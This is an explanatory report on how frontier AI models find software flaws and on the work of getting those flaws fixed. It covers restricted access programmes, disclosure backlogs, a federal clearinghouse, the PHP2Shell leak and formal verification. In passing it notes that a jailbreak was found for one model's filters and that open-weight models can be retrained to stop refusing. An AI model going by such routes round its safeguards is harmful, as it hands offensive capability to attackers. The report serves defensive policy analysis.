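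OpenAI offers something similar through security and consulting firms, which use the model without sharing access to it and pass on their findings. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names Accenture, IBM and Cloudflare among them. A hospital can get help from a company it already employs, though it still has to pay for it. OpenAI has also promised every verified US government body, including state, local and tribal ones, access to Daybreak Blue at half price. City-owned water utilities may qualify, but private ones would not.

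The companies offer free help to volunteer maintainers. More than 30 open-source projects, including curl and Python, had joined OpenAI's Patch the Planet initiative by the time ITPro reported on it. Anthropic's August plans included $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software.

Even if customers can't access the model directly, the list of flaws it finds can help an attacker, as the Pixfold patch did. Anthropic intends its scanner for code that customers own, but Pixfold's code is public, so a criminal could copy it into a private account and scan it. The criminal would learn about flaws that affect every hospital using Pixfold and would then need only an exploit. A provider can reduce this risk by checking who maintains the code, or by reporting serious flaws in public projects to their maintainers first.

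### Whether a head start works

All these programmes rest on a similar argument. Anthropic says Glasswing gave defenders "a window of time to find and fix vulnerabilities" before similar models became widely available or reached attackers. For this to work, defenders have to get the model first and finish repairing their software before attackers have something comparable.

Glasswing's members got Mythos Preview first, and many had used it for several weeks before the public knew of it. Anthropic has reported no malicious use of any Mythos model, but OpenAI warns in its application form that its extra checks will not prevent all misuse. Most defenders did not get early access and had to wait for Glasswing's members to release fixes.

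By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the difficulty had shifted from finding flaws to checking, reporting and fixing them. Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until it is fixed. The hospital in the Pixfold example installs its fix on 1 June, 55 days after Glasswing began. Anthropic's disclosure policy gives maintainers up to 135 days, so a two-month head start could easily end before some flaws were fixed.

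OpenAI was clearly close behind Anthropic. It released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April, little more than two weeks after Anthropic's announcement. GPT-5.5 could also finish the UK government's simulated company network, though only in a minority of attempts. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, finished it in 7 of 10 attempts, about as often as the newer version of Mythos Preview. One test cannot show that the models were equal in everything.

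GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had filters, so their release did not give every criminal the same ability. How much time defenders had depended on how well those filters worked, and researchers found a jailbreak for Sol within weeks. Anthropic was more worried about models without filters. In June 2026 it predicted that within 6 to 12 months many companies would have models like Mythos, and that some might release them without protection against misuse.

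The head start therefore helped most with software that its makers fix quickly and that updates automatically, such as web browsers, and least with systems that their owners update slowly, including many in hospitals and factories. Those owners would benefit more from staff to install the fixes than from getting the model a month earlier.

### When anyone can download the model

Access tiers work because the model runs on the developer's computers. The developer can check who is asking, filter the answers, keep records and close an account. None of this is possible once the developer publishes the weights. A criminal can run the model on rented machines, where no one else sees the requests, and retrain it to stop refusing. The developer cannot withdraw the model, because copies will remain. Meta (with its Llama models) and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have published the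 weights of many capable models.

The UK's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models in mid-2026. At that lag, they would have caught up with Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. But Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, which would move the date to between March and June 2027. With the full range of Epoch AI's estimate, 3 to 13 months, the date could fall anywhere from November 2026 to December 2027. The AI Security Institute warns against predictions of this kind, so a developer should plan for the early end of the range.

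As open-weight models catch up with a closed model, restricting it does less good because attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Honest users still face refusals and paperwork, so the developer should then loosen the rules for that model and keep strict vetting for newer ones. OpenAI's tiers already work roughly this way, since Blue users get fewer refusals on older models than on the latest.

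Defenders can use open-weight models too. The hospital could examine its patient portal without applying to anyone or sending its code to another company. Google argues that smaller open-weight models may struggle with complex repairs and that teams may have to build their own tools, which would be hard for a hospital with two technicians. Criminals face the same limits, but they need only one working exploit, while the hospital has to repair every serious flaw.

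## Getting discovered flaws fixed

AI models find flaws quickly, but people still do most of the work of getting them fixed. In open-source projects, many of those people are volunteers who already had too much to do.

### From a suspected flaw to an installed fix

Suppose Anthropic had scanned Pixfold and its model had flagged the missing length check. At this point the finding is only a suspicion, which Anthropic counts as a "candidate". The model may also report the same bug several times, such as once for each kind of picture that triggers it, so someone has to remove the duplicates, which Anthropic has found difficult. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered three of its published totals in November because many flaws it had reported to maintainers duplicated its other findings.

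Someone then has to prove that the flaw is real. Anthropic uses six outside security firms for most of this work. A reviewer feeds Pixfold an oversized caption, confirms that it overwrites memory, rates the severity and writes a report. Reviewers rate the severity themselves because Mythos Preview often rates flaws too high. Anthropic reported that by May 2026, reviewers had examined 1,752 suspected flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 as high or critical.

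The report goes privately to Pixfold's maintainers, who write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else and release a new version. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average leaves out flaws that haven't been patched yet. The hospital's technicians then have to install the new version, which takes another four weeks in the Pixfold example.

AI has sped up some of these steps much more than others. Several Glasswing partners told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Patching is also faster where companies repair their own code. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, a less capable model than Mythos Preview. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Engineers at these companies can change the code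 as soon as they agree with a finding, whereas a patch an outsider sends to Pixfold has to wait until a volunteer has time to read it and trusts it.

### Anthropic's count of open-source flaws

Anthropic and its partners found 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks of Glasswing, but Anthropic did not say how many had been fixed. It publishes much more about its own scans of open-source software, including a public dashboard of the findings (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records what the dashboard showed in May.

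| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

These figures cover flaws of every severity. Of the 530 high or critical ones that Anthropic had reported by May, maintainers had patched 75.

Human review is the slowest step before a report goes out. By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. The confirmed bugs include some that others had already reported and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws to maintainers, and it says it lacks the capacity to report many of the others. It sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without outside review, in some cases because they had asked for unreviewed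 findings. Some of these may be false alarms, which the maintainers then have to weed out.

Between the two dates, the number of flaws Anthropic had reported grew by about 150 a week, and the number patched grew by about 23. The number of reported but unpatched flaws rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. The real situation is probably somewhat better, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some of the reports were still recent. But even if many patches went uncounted, patching would still be well behind reporting.

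The security company VulnCheck made the gap look even wider. Five months into Glasswing, it calculated that only 202 of 26,153 findings (0.8%) had led to a fix. Most of those findings were candidates that Anthropic had not yet reported, so no maintainer could have fixed them. The share of reported flaws that have been fixed is a fairer measure of how maintainers are coping. VulnCheck's figure still matters to the hospital, because an attacker with a similar model could also find the unreported flaws.

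### Why published findings lag behind the models

Under coordinated disclosure, the public doesn't learn what a model has found until months later. By then Anthropic may have a stronger model. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while almost none of the flaws had a patch.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of hashes, which gives outsiders a limited check on its vulnerability findings. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing the text changes the code. Anthropic publishes the hash of each finding early and the text after the disclosure period. Outsiders can then recompute the hash to confirm that nobody rewrote the finding in between. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November.

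The hashes cannot show whether the undisclosed findings are real. The ledger's commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared. The flaws that are now public are better evidence, and they include serious ones in Linux, the encryption library OpenSSL and the web server nginx. Mythos Preview also built an exploit for a flaw in wolfSSL, another encryption library, that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. Maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

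### What maintainers say about AI reports

Daniel Stenberg has seen both good and bad AI-assisted bug reports at curl. He praised a long list of problems that the researcher Joshua Rogers had found with AI tools, which led to about 50 fixes. Rogers had picked out the findings worth a maintainer's time. A few months later, in January 2026, Stenberg ended the project's cash rewards for bug reports after a flood of worthless submissions written with AI. These often described attacks that could not happen, and curl's volunteers had to read the code to establish that.

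By spring 2026 many AI reports were accurate, as Greg Kroah-Hartman had noticed at Linux. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that worries about false reports were "probably a bit outdated". But several maintainers told Anthropic that they had too little time for the reports they were getting, and some asked it to slow down so that they could design patches.

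A good report on Pixfold would name the version and the line with the missing check, and include a picture that triggers the bug. It would also explain how an attacker could get such a picture to a server, since a bug that outsiders can't reach is less urgent. A suggested patch helps if the reporter has tested it.

### How a backlog grows, and what reduces it

Suppose a group of open-source projects receives 500 valid reports a week and fixes 200. After twelve weeks, 3,600 of the 6,000 reports are still open. Each fix takes ten hours: four to check the report, four to write and test the patch, and two to release it. The maintainers therefore have 2,000 hours a week between them. These invented figures can be used to compare the remedies.

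| Change | Hours per fix | Possible fixes per week | Open after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 200 | 3,600 |
| Better reports: checking takes 1 hour | 7 | 286 | about 2,570 |
| Ready-made patches: patch work takes 2 hours | 8 | 250 | 3,000 |
| Paid maintainers: 50% more hours | 10 | 300 | 2,400 |
| All three | 5 | 600 | 0 |
| Ranking by exposure | 10 | 200 | 3,600, but the less urgent ones |

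None of the first three remedies is enough alone, but together they clear the queue. Bad reports lengthen it. If each valid report came with a false one that took four hours to reject, the maintainers would fix only 143 flaws a week and have nearly 4,300 open.

The table still allows two hours for a ready-made patch because a maintainer has to read and test it. A model can write the patch, and research on automated patching may shorten the checking too, but the maintainer is responsible for the result. Paying maintainers is the most direct way to get more of their time. Anthropic supports Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that helps maintainers process reports. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, proposes that governments fund maintainers and require software companies to spend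 a percentage of their profits on the free libraries they use.

Ranking reports by danger can prevent the most harm per hour of work, even though it does not shorten the queue. Suppose 100 of the 500 weekly reports concern flaws that attackers can easily reach in widely used systems. After twelve weeks, maintainers working in order of arrival would still have 720 of these 1,200 dangerous flaws to fix, while maintainers who always took the dangerous ones first would have fixed them all. CISA has moved in this direction. In September it ended its weekly lists of new vulnerabilities to concentrate on helping companies set priorities, according to *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach* (Geller, 2026).

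Some maintainers asked for slower reporting, but this only moves the backlog from them to Anthropic. The delay can be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to check its findings and report the most serious ones first. In the meantime, the unreported flaws remain unfixed and the maintainers don't know about them.

### Deadlines, and maintainers who do not reply

A deadline puts pressure on a maintainer who would otherwise ignore a report. Anthropic's 90-day deadline is common practice. If a patch arrives sooner, Anthropic publishes the details about 45 days after the patch. Pixfold's maintainers released their patch on 4 May, so Anthropic would publish around 18 June. The hospital updates on 1 June and is safe by then, but a clinic that updates every three months might not be.

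Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, gives developers 90 days to patch a flaw and publishes the details 30 days after the patch. In July 2025 the team began naming the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw, without technical details, so that companies that build on the product could prepare for an update. When OpenAI introduced its flaw-finding agent Aardvark in October 2025, it said it would avoid rigid deadlines because they put pressure on software developers.

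OpenAI's approach is easier on overworked volunteers and avoids publishing unfixed flaws, but it puts no deadline pressure on negligent companies. The case for deadlines has become harder to judge now that models produce thousands of reports. A 90-day limit made sense when a project received a few serious reports a year, but a project with a hundred open reports may miss it however hard its maintainers work. Long delays have also become riskier, because an attacker's model may find the same flaw.

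Some maintainers never answer. By November, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of Anthropic's 5,087 reports, leaving about 1,450 with no reply on record. If a maintainer hasn't replied by a fixed deadline, publishing the flaw alerts attackers while there is no patch, but it also lets a hospital that uses the software switch off the affected feature. Before the deadline, the AI developer can ask the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University to find another contact. The center normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. If the project has been abandoned, the AI developer may have to approach the companies that distribute the software, since they can patch or remove it themselves.

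### Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse

The US government has tried to coordinate work on the large number of reported flaws. Section 2(d) of President Trump's Executive Order 14409, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury 30 days from 2 June 2026 to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and other officials. The clearinghouse is meant to prevent duplicate scans, confirm which flaws are real, and decide which patches to prepare and distribute first. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

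The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle and said it had already begun to receive and rank vulnerabilities. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a senior official told reporters that Gold Eagle first removes duplicates and checks the findings, and that a team of industry and government engineers then ranks and fixes them. The official also said the government would use Anthropic's Mythos to search for flaws.

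Reports come in through VINCE, a platform that the CERT Coordination Center's parent institute runs. If Anthropic, OpenAI and a bank all reported the Pixfold bug, Gold Eagle could combine their reports into one for Pixfold's maintainers. It could then warn hospitals that use Pixfold, many of which might not know that their patient portal contains it. Lorenc thinks the government has an important role in giving such warnings, along with advice on what to do.

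Gold Eagle has not yet shown that it can get flaws fixed on a large scale. At the launch, the White House did not say how many flaws had been received or fixed, and a month later Cybersecurity Dive found that the government had still explained little about how the clearinghouse would work. CISA then changed the reporting system. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, anyone who wanted CISA to act on a report would have to use a new platform, VINCE-NT, after 17 November.

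Moussouris doubts that the CERT Coordination Center has enough analysts, and warns that reports could wait weeks or months for review. She also points out that Gold Eagle can coordinate only its own participants, and that outside researchers will keep scanning what they like and writing directly to maintainers. Three industry projects with overlapping aims started at about the same time: the Linux Foundation's Akrites, Chainguard's Athena, and Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat. A maintainer could end up dealing with several clearinghouses.

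A central store of unfixed flaws is also an obvious target, since an intruder could collect flaws in hundreds of products at once. Companies have another reason to hesitate: sharing an unfixed flaw in their own product might expose them to lawsuits or action by regulators. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share threat information, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), advised participants to seek contractual protection in case the law lapsed. Shane Barney, a former government security chief, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies that report their own flaws need clearer legal protection.

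Central ranking also has limits. Moussouris argues that a hospital, a bank and a federal agency will rarely need the same patches in the same order. The hospital might fix its patient portal before its accounting software, while the bank would fix its accounting software first. The government may know which industries a foreign group is about to attack, which no maintainer can know. Gold Eagle would be most useful if it supplied that intelligence and let each organization decide the final order.

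### PHP: a leak before the patch

In October 2026, a leak made two critical flaws in PHP public one day before their planned announcement, according to *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026). PHP is the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and the flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that security researchers had found them with the help of OpenAI and Google models. Someone published a working exploit the same week.

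PHP's maintainers were able to release fixes quickly, on 21 October, because the patches were almost ready when the leak came. If it had come a month earlier, website owners might have had to choose between running a vulnerable server and shutting it down. Some faced that choice anyway. According to Kelly's *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (2026), security agencies told them to patch at once or go offline. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

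Attackers may have known about the flaws before the leak. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Perhaps somebody involved in the disclosure had talked, or an attacker had found the flaws independently. Either way, a maintainer who keeps a flaw private cannot assume that attackers don't know about it. Telling as few people as possible and having a release ready to go out early both help.

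The emergency continued after the fix was published. InfoQ describes operators who spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked. CISA gave federal agencies until 29 October to fix their servers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws*). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

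On 19 November PHP patched seven more critical flaws, including one that the October update had not fully fixed (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Website owners who had worked through the night in October had to update again. A model that writes patches quickly would not have prevented the incomplete fix unless someone had also tested the patch against slightly different forms of the attack.

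### HAWK: a flaw found before deployment

A flaw is easiest to fix in a system that nobody uses yet. HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard, was designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Computers use digital signatures to check that a message or software update comes from the right sender. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years when Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

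Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the work needed to break it. Halving a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 therefore cuts that work from about 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁶⁴, which is within reach of a well-funded attacker.

Anthropic published the attack on 28 July 2026, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). They had no users to warn and no updates to distribute. If governments and companies had already built HAWK into their products, each would have had to replace it, and signatures made with it would have come under suspicion.

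Most software that hospitals depend on is already in use, so developers can't catch its existing flaws before release, but they can do so for new code. Anthropic reported in June that many Glasswing partners now run Mythos Preview on their software before releasing it. Flaws caught at this stage don't add to maintainers' backlogs.

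## Funding research that makes software harder to attack

A patch removes one flaw, but a hospital's software contains many, so AI developers also fund research that could prevent whole groups of flaws or make each repair cheaper. They spend some of this money on their own tools and support outside researchers mostly by letting them use their models for free.

### Five uses for a research budget

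| Research | How it works | When it pays off | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | A model or fuzzer searches code for mistakes | Within weeks, if somebody fixes what it finds | A lot, since the same search serves them |
| Automated patching | A model writes a fix and tests it | Within months | Little, though a published patch reveals the flaw |
| Proving code correct | A computer checks a proof that a program never misbehaves in a stated way | Weeks for a small library, years for a large system | Little, though a failed proof can point to a flaw |
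| Safer languages | Programmers or models rewrite old code in a language that prevents memory errors | Years | Almost nothing |
| Detecting intrusions | Software watches computers and networks for signs of an attack | As soon as someone installs it | Some, if they can test their malware against it |

Finding flaws probably needs the least new money. Maintainers are already far behind on the flaws reported to them, so finding more flaws faster would mostly add to their backlog. A developer with $10 million might put $4 million into patching (including pay for the people who review patches), $3 million into proofs and safer languages, $2 million into detection, and $1 million into finding the kinds of flaws that current tools miss. This split is only a starting point, and a company whose customers run many old devices, for example, should spend more on detection.

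Detection can limit the damage after an attacker gets in. If someone broke in through Pixfold, the hospital's monitoring could still detect that a program for displaying pictures had started copying patient records. But attackers adapt, as the Russian-speaking espionage group did when its AI agents rewrote its malware. Research on signs that are hard to disguise, such as bulk copying of records, should therefore stay useful for longer than research on recognising particular malware.

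### Tools that find flaws and write patches

Google DeepMind has built Big Sleep, a tool that finds software flaws, and CodeMender, a tool that repairs them. Google executives credit the two tools with finding and fixing deep flaws in systems as complex as Chrome, but *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2026) does not give the number of flaws found or fixed.

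Suppose a fuzzer crashes Pixfold with an oversized caption. CodeMender traces the crash to the missing length check, writes a fix, and tests whether the crash is gone and everything else still works. A second model can compare the program's behaviour before and after the fix, and CodeMender revises the patch if the comparison reveals a problem (Google DeepMind, 2025). Human researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project. Open-source projects accepted 72 of CodeMender's fixes in its first six months, according to TechRadar's *DeepMind's latest AI tool wants to detect and repair software vulnerabilities*. That rate, about 12 a month, is far too slow to clear a backlog of thousands.

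In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service for fuzzing open-source software. A maintainer can now receive a tested patch along with the private bug report. The patches cover only memory flaws in C and C++, and Google sends none to projects that ban AI-written code. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) says that Google engineers review the patches during the test phase, which saves maintainers time but limits how many patches Google can send. The paper does not report how many patches maintainers accept, so it is hard to know how much work the service saves.

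OpenAI's agent Aardvark, which finds flaws and helps fix them, became Codex Security in March 2026, when business and university customers got a free month of use (OpenAI, *Introducing Aardvark*). In July OpenAI published the code of its command-line tool but kept control of who could use the scanner itself (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*). Programmers can therefore inspect the tool and build it into their own work, while an attacker gains little from the published part. Codex Security competes with Anthropic's Claude Security.

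Most of these tools are best at finding flaws that make a program crash. They rarely detect logic bugs, where the program runs normally but breaks a rule it should follow, such as by showing one patient another patient's records. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. Small teams may therefore not need elaborate software around the model.

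### What the AI Cyber Challenge measured

The largest public test of automated patching predates the current models. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on real open-source software, including curl. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them written by hand so that models could not recall the answers from training. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, explain that a patch earned up to six points and a demonstration of a flaw at most two, because a patch helps maintainers more. Late or inaccurate submissions earned less.

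The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43 (68% of those planted), up from 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that they took 45 minutes per patch on average. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They patched 11 of the 12 in Java but, as CyberScoop reported, none of the six in C. Eighteen flaws are too few for a firm conclusion, but the difference is a reason not to assume that results on planted flaws carry over to natural ones.

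DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. A "task" was any successful submission, including a correct judgement on somebody else's bug report, so this figure is not the cost of a fix. The seven teams spent $359,000 in all, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. That is about $6,600 for each of the 43 planted and 11 real flaws they patched. One system working alone might cost less per fix, since all seven teams often did the same work.

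### Making memory errors harmless

The Pixfold bug is dangerous because Pixfold is written in C, a language that lets a program write past the end of a reserved space in memory. The compiler for Rust, a newer language, rejects many memory mistakes and adds checks for others. If Pixfold were written in Rust, an oversized caption might still crash the portal, but it would not let a stranger take over the server.

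Rewriting old code takes years, and the new version can lose some behaviour that other programs rely on. Anthropic used Claude for a related task, writing an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the interpreter gave the same results as standard Python on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs. OpenNET describes the remaining differences, about 850, as known edge cases, but a hospital would want to know about each one before switching.

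A quicker option is to keep the C code and add automatic length checks. DeepMind's CodeMender has done this in parts of libwebp, a library for opening pictures. DeepMind says the checks would have blocked an exploit of a serious 2023 flaw, according to Particle News' *DeepMind introduces CodeMender, an autonomous agent to fix software vulnerabilities*. Such checks can be more useful than a patch for one flaw because they also protect against similar mistakes that nobody has found yet.

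Rust's standard library, which most Rust programs use, contains sections that the compiler cannot fully check. The Rust Foundation and Amazon Web Services have run a contest since November 2024 to prove that the library is safe. The foundation describes the contest in *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*.

### Proving that code is correct

Formal verification proves that a program handles every caption safely, not just the ones tested. The first step is to write down a property that the program should always have. Pixfold reserves 200 bytes, at positions 0 to 199, so the property could be that it never writes a caption byte anywhere else.

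Let *n* be the length of the caption. The patched program rejects the caption if *n* > 200. Otherwise it copies the bytes to positions 0, 1, …, *n* − 1. There are two cases:

- If *n* > 200, the program copies nothing, so it writes nothing outside the space.
- If *n* ≤ 200, the last position it writes to is *n* − 1, which is at most 199.

Together the cases cover every possible caption. The same proof fails for the old version of Pixfold, because a 201-byte caption puts its last byte at position 200. Attempting a proof can therefore uncover a bug that years of testing missed.

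Proofs about real programs are much longer, so a program called a proof checker goes through every step. This makes the work unusually suitable for language models, because nobody has to trust the model. As Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, a model may write nonsense, but the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

Somebody still has to check that the proof describes the real program. Suppose Pixfold stores the length as a 16-bit number, which counts up to 65,535 and then starts again from 0. A caption of 65,636 bytes would have a stored length of 100 and pass the check. If Pixfold then copied the whole caption, it would overwrite memory. This could happen despite the proof because the proof treated *n* as an ordinary whole number.

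Andrews and Zhang (2026) guard against this kind of error in *Formalizing CPython*. They had AI agents translate the functions of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into the proof language Lean, including the way computer arithmetic wraps around to 0. The agents test each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything. They have finished 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython. The work has also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

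A property can also be too weak. A version of Pixfold that rejected every caption would never write outside the space, but it would be useless. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that when proofs are easy to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right property and describing the program accurately. Their company sells help with both tasks, but the two Pixfold examples support their argument.

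### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Anthropic and the startup Theorem proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks.

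They started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests. Each test is a small program that passes any input it receives to part of a library, and the fuzzer tries as many inputs as it can. Claude instead had to prove that no input could make the test program fail. For a compiled program of about 18,000 instructions, the proof ran to around 600,000 lines. That was too long for a person to read in full, so the proof checker Rocq checked it.

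EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the guarantee. For 239 such test programs, and for every input under 64 MB, the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs leave out:

- **Code the tests do not reach.** A library may have many functions that none of its fuzz tests use.
- **Wrong but orderly behaviour.** A program that shows the wrong patient's record without crashing still satisfies the property.
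- **Other kinds of computer.** The proofs cover programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few servers use.
- **Programs that do several things at once.** The proofs assume a single thread of work, and a web server usually runs many.
- **Code loaded from separate files.** Each proof covers one self-contained program, while most installed software loads shared libraries as it starts.
- **The surroundings.** The proofs rely on a simplified description of Linux, a fixed amount of memory and hardware that works correctly.

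The hospital's portal probably falls outside the guarantee on several of these points. It may still benefit from the bugs Claude found while working on the proofs. OpenNET reports hundreds that fuzzing had missed, including a memory overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text files. Claude patched some libraries before it could complete the proofs. Those proofs apply to the patched code, so they don't protect users until maintainers adopt the changes and users install them.

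Some of these limits are already easing. In the same project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows its published standard, a much stronger result than showing that it does not crash. A week later, the security firms Zellic and V12 published a proof covering a whole program for x86, the type of processor in most servers. Leip believes it is the first of its kind (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, 2026). Google DeepMind has a similar system, AlphaProof Code, which can verify cryptographic software, according to TWiT's *What Is Formal Code Verification and Why Does it Matter* (2026).

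For now, a funder will get the most from verifying small, widely used libraries. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests codebases under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk choice, provided there is a concrete plan for getting people to use the verified version. libexif, which reads the information stored in photographs, is well under that limit at about 16,000 lines, while the network analysis program Wireshark has 4.9 million. The same article recommends funding faster measures alongside proofs. Keles (2026) is very optimistic about formal verification but, in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, takes little comfort from hearing that a system is "formally verified".

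### What credits buy, and what cash buys

The largest sums that AI companies have announced for defenders are credits for using the companies' own models. Anthropic announced $100 million in credits for Project Glasswing, and OpenAI announced $10 million for its Cybersecurity Grant Program. Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash to open-source security. In March 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI pledged a combined $12.5 million to open-source security, partly to help maintainers deal with AI-generated reports.

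Credits cost a company less than their face value, because it sets the price and pays only for the computing. They may also win the company future customers. But credits can provide access to restricted models, which is often not for sale. No volunteer project could have bought access to Mythos Preview in April. At that model's prices, $100 million would pay for between 16,000 and 80,000 attempts of 50 million tokens each. Credits are especially useful to specialists who already have staff. OpenAI's first recipients included Trail of Bits, the security firm that came second in DARPA's challenge.

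Cash pays for a maintainer's time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a maintainer costs $150,000 for 1,600 hours of work a year and that a fix takes ten hours. Anthropic's $4 million would then pay for about 4,300 fixes, close to the number of its reports that were still open in November. Few people know a given project well enough to repair it, so money could not clear the backlog quickly, but a modest shift from credits to cash would probably help a great deal.

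Recipients can also spend cash on other companies' models, testing equipment or ordinary computing. The finalists in DARPA's challenge each had $50,000 in model credits for the last round, but together they used only $82,000 of the $350,000 available. More than three quarters of their spending went on other computing. More credits would not have helped those teams, although today's models may take a larger share of spending. Using credits to search for flaws can even leave maintainers worse off, because they then have more reports to read. A developer could include cash with every large grant of credits, so that whoever finds the flaws can pay somebody to fix them.

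### Whether defenders win in the long run

Optimists expect defenders to win eventually because a fixed flaw stays fixed. An attacker's discovery loses its value once everyone has the patch, and with enough searching, few flaws should remain in a program. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* goes further, suggesting that AI could prove vulnerabilities absent, so that security no longer depends on racing to patch. Galois sells formal verification, but its argument does not depend on that commercial interest.

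New code weakens the argument. Suppose a company's software has 1,000 flaws. Each year the company removes 30% of them (*r*), and its programmers introduce 200 new ones (*a*). The number of flaws then settles at *a*/*r*, or about 667, where removals balance additions. If AI helps programmers write twice as much code of the same quality, the number rises to about 1,333. If programmers still introduce 200 flaws a year but checks before release catch 80% of them, it falls to about 133. In the long run, checking new code therefore matters as much as searching old code. A proof about one version of a program also does not cover the next, so a model would have to prove each new version again, which is practical only if proofs stay cheap.

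Some fixes are incomplete, as PHP's October update was, and even a perfect fix protects only the machines that receive it. A hospital may have a scanner or an infusion pump whose maker no longer issues updates. For such a device, a published patch helps only attackers, and more searching by defenders leads to more of these patches. These devices need to be isolated from the rest of the network, closely monitored or replaced, and better models for finding flaws will not do any of that.

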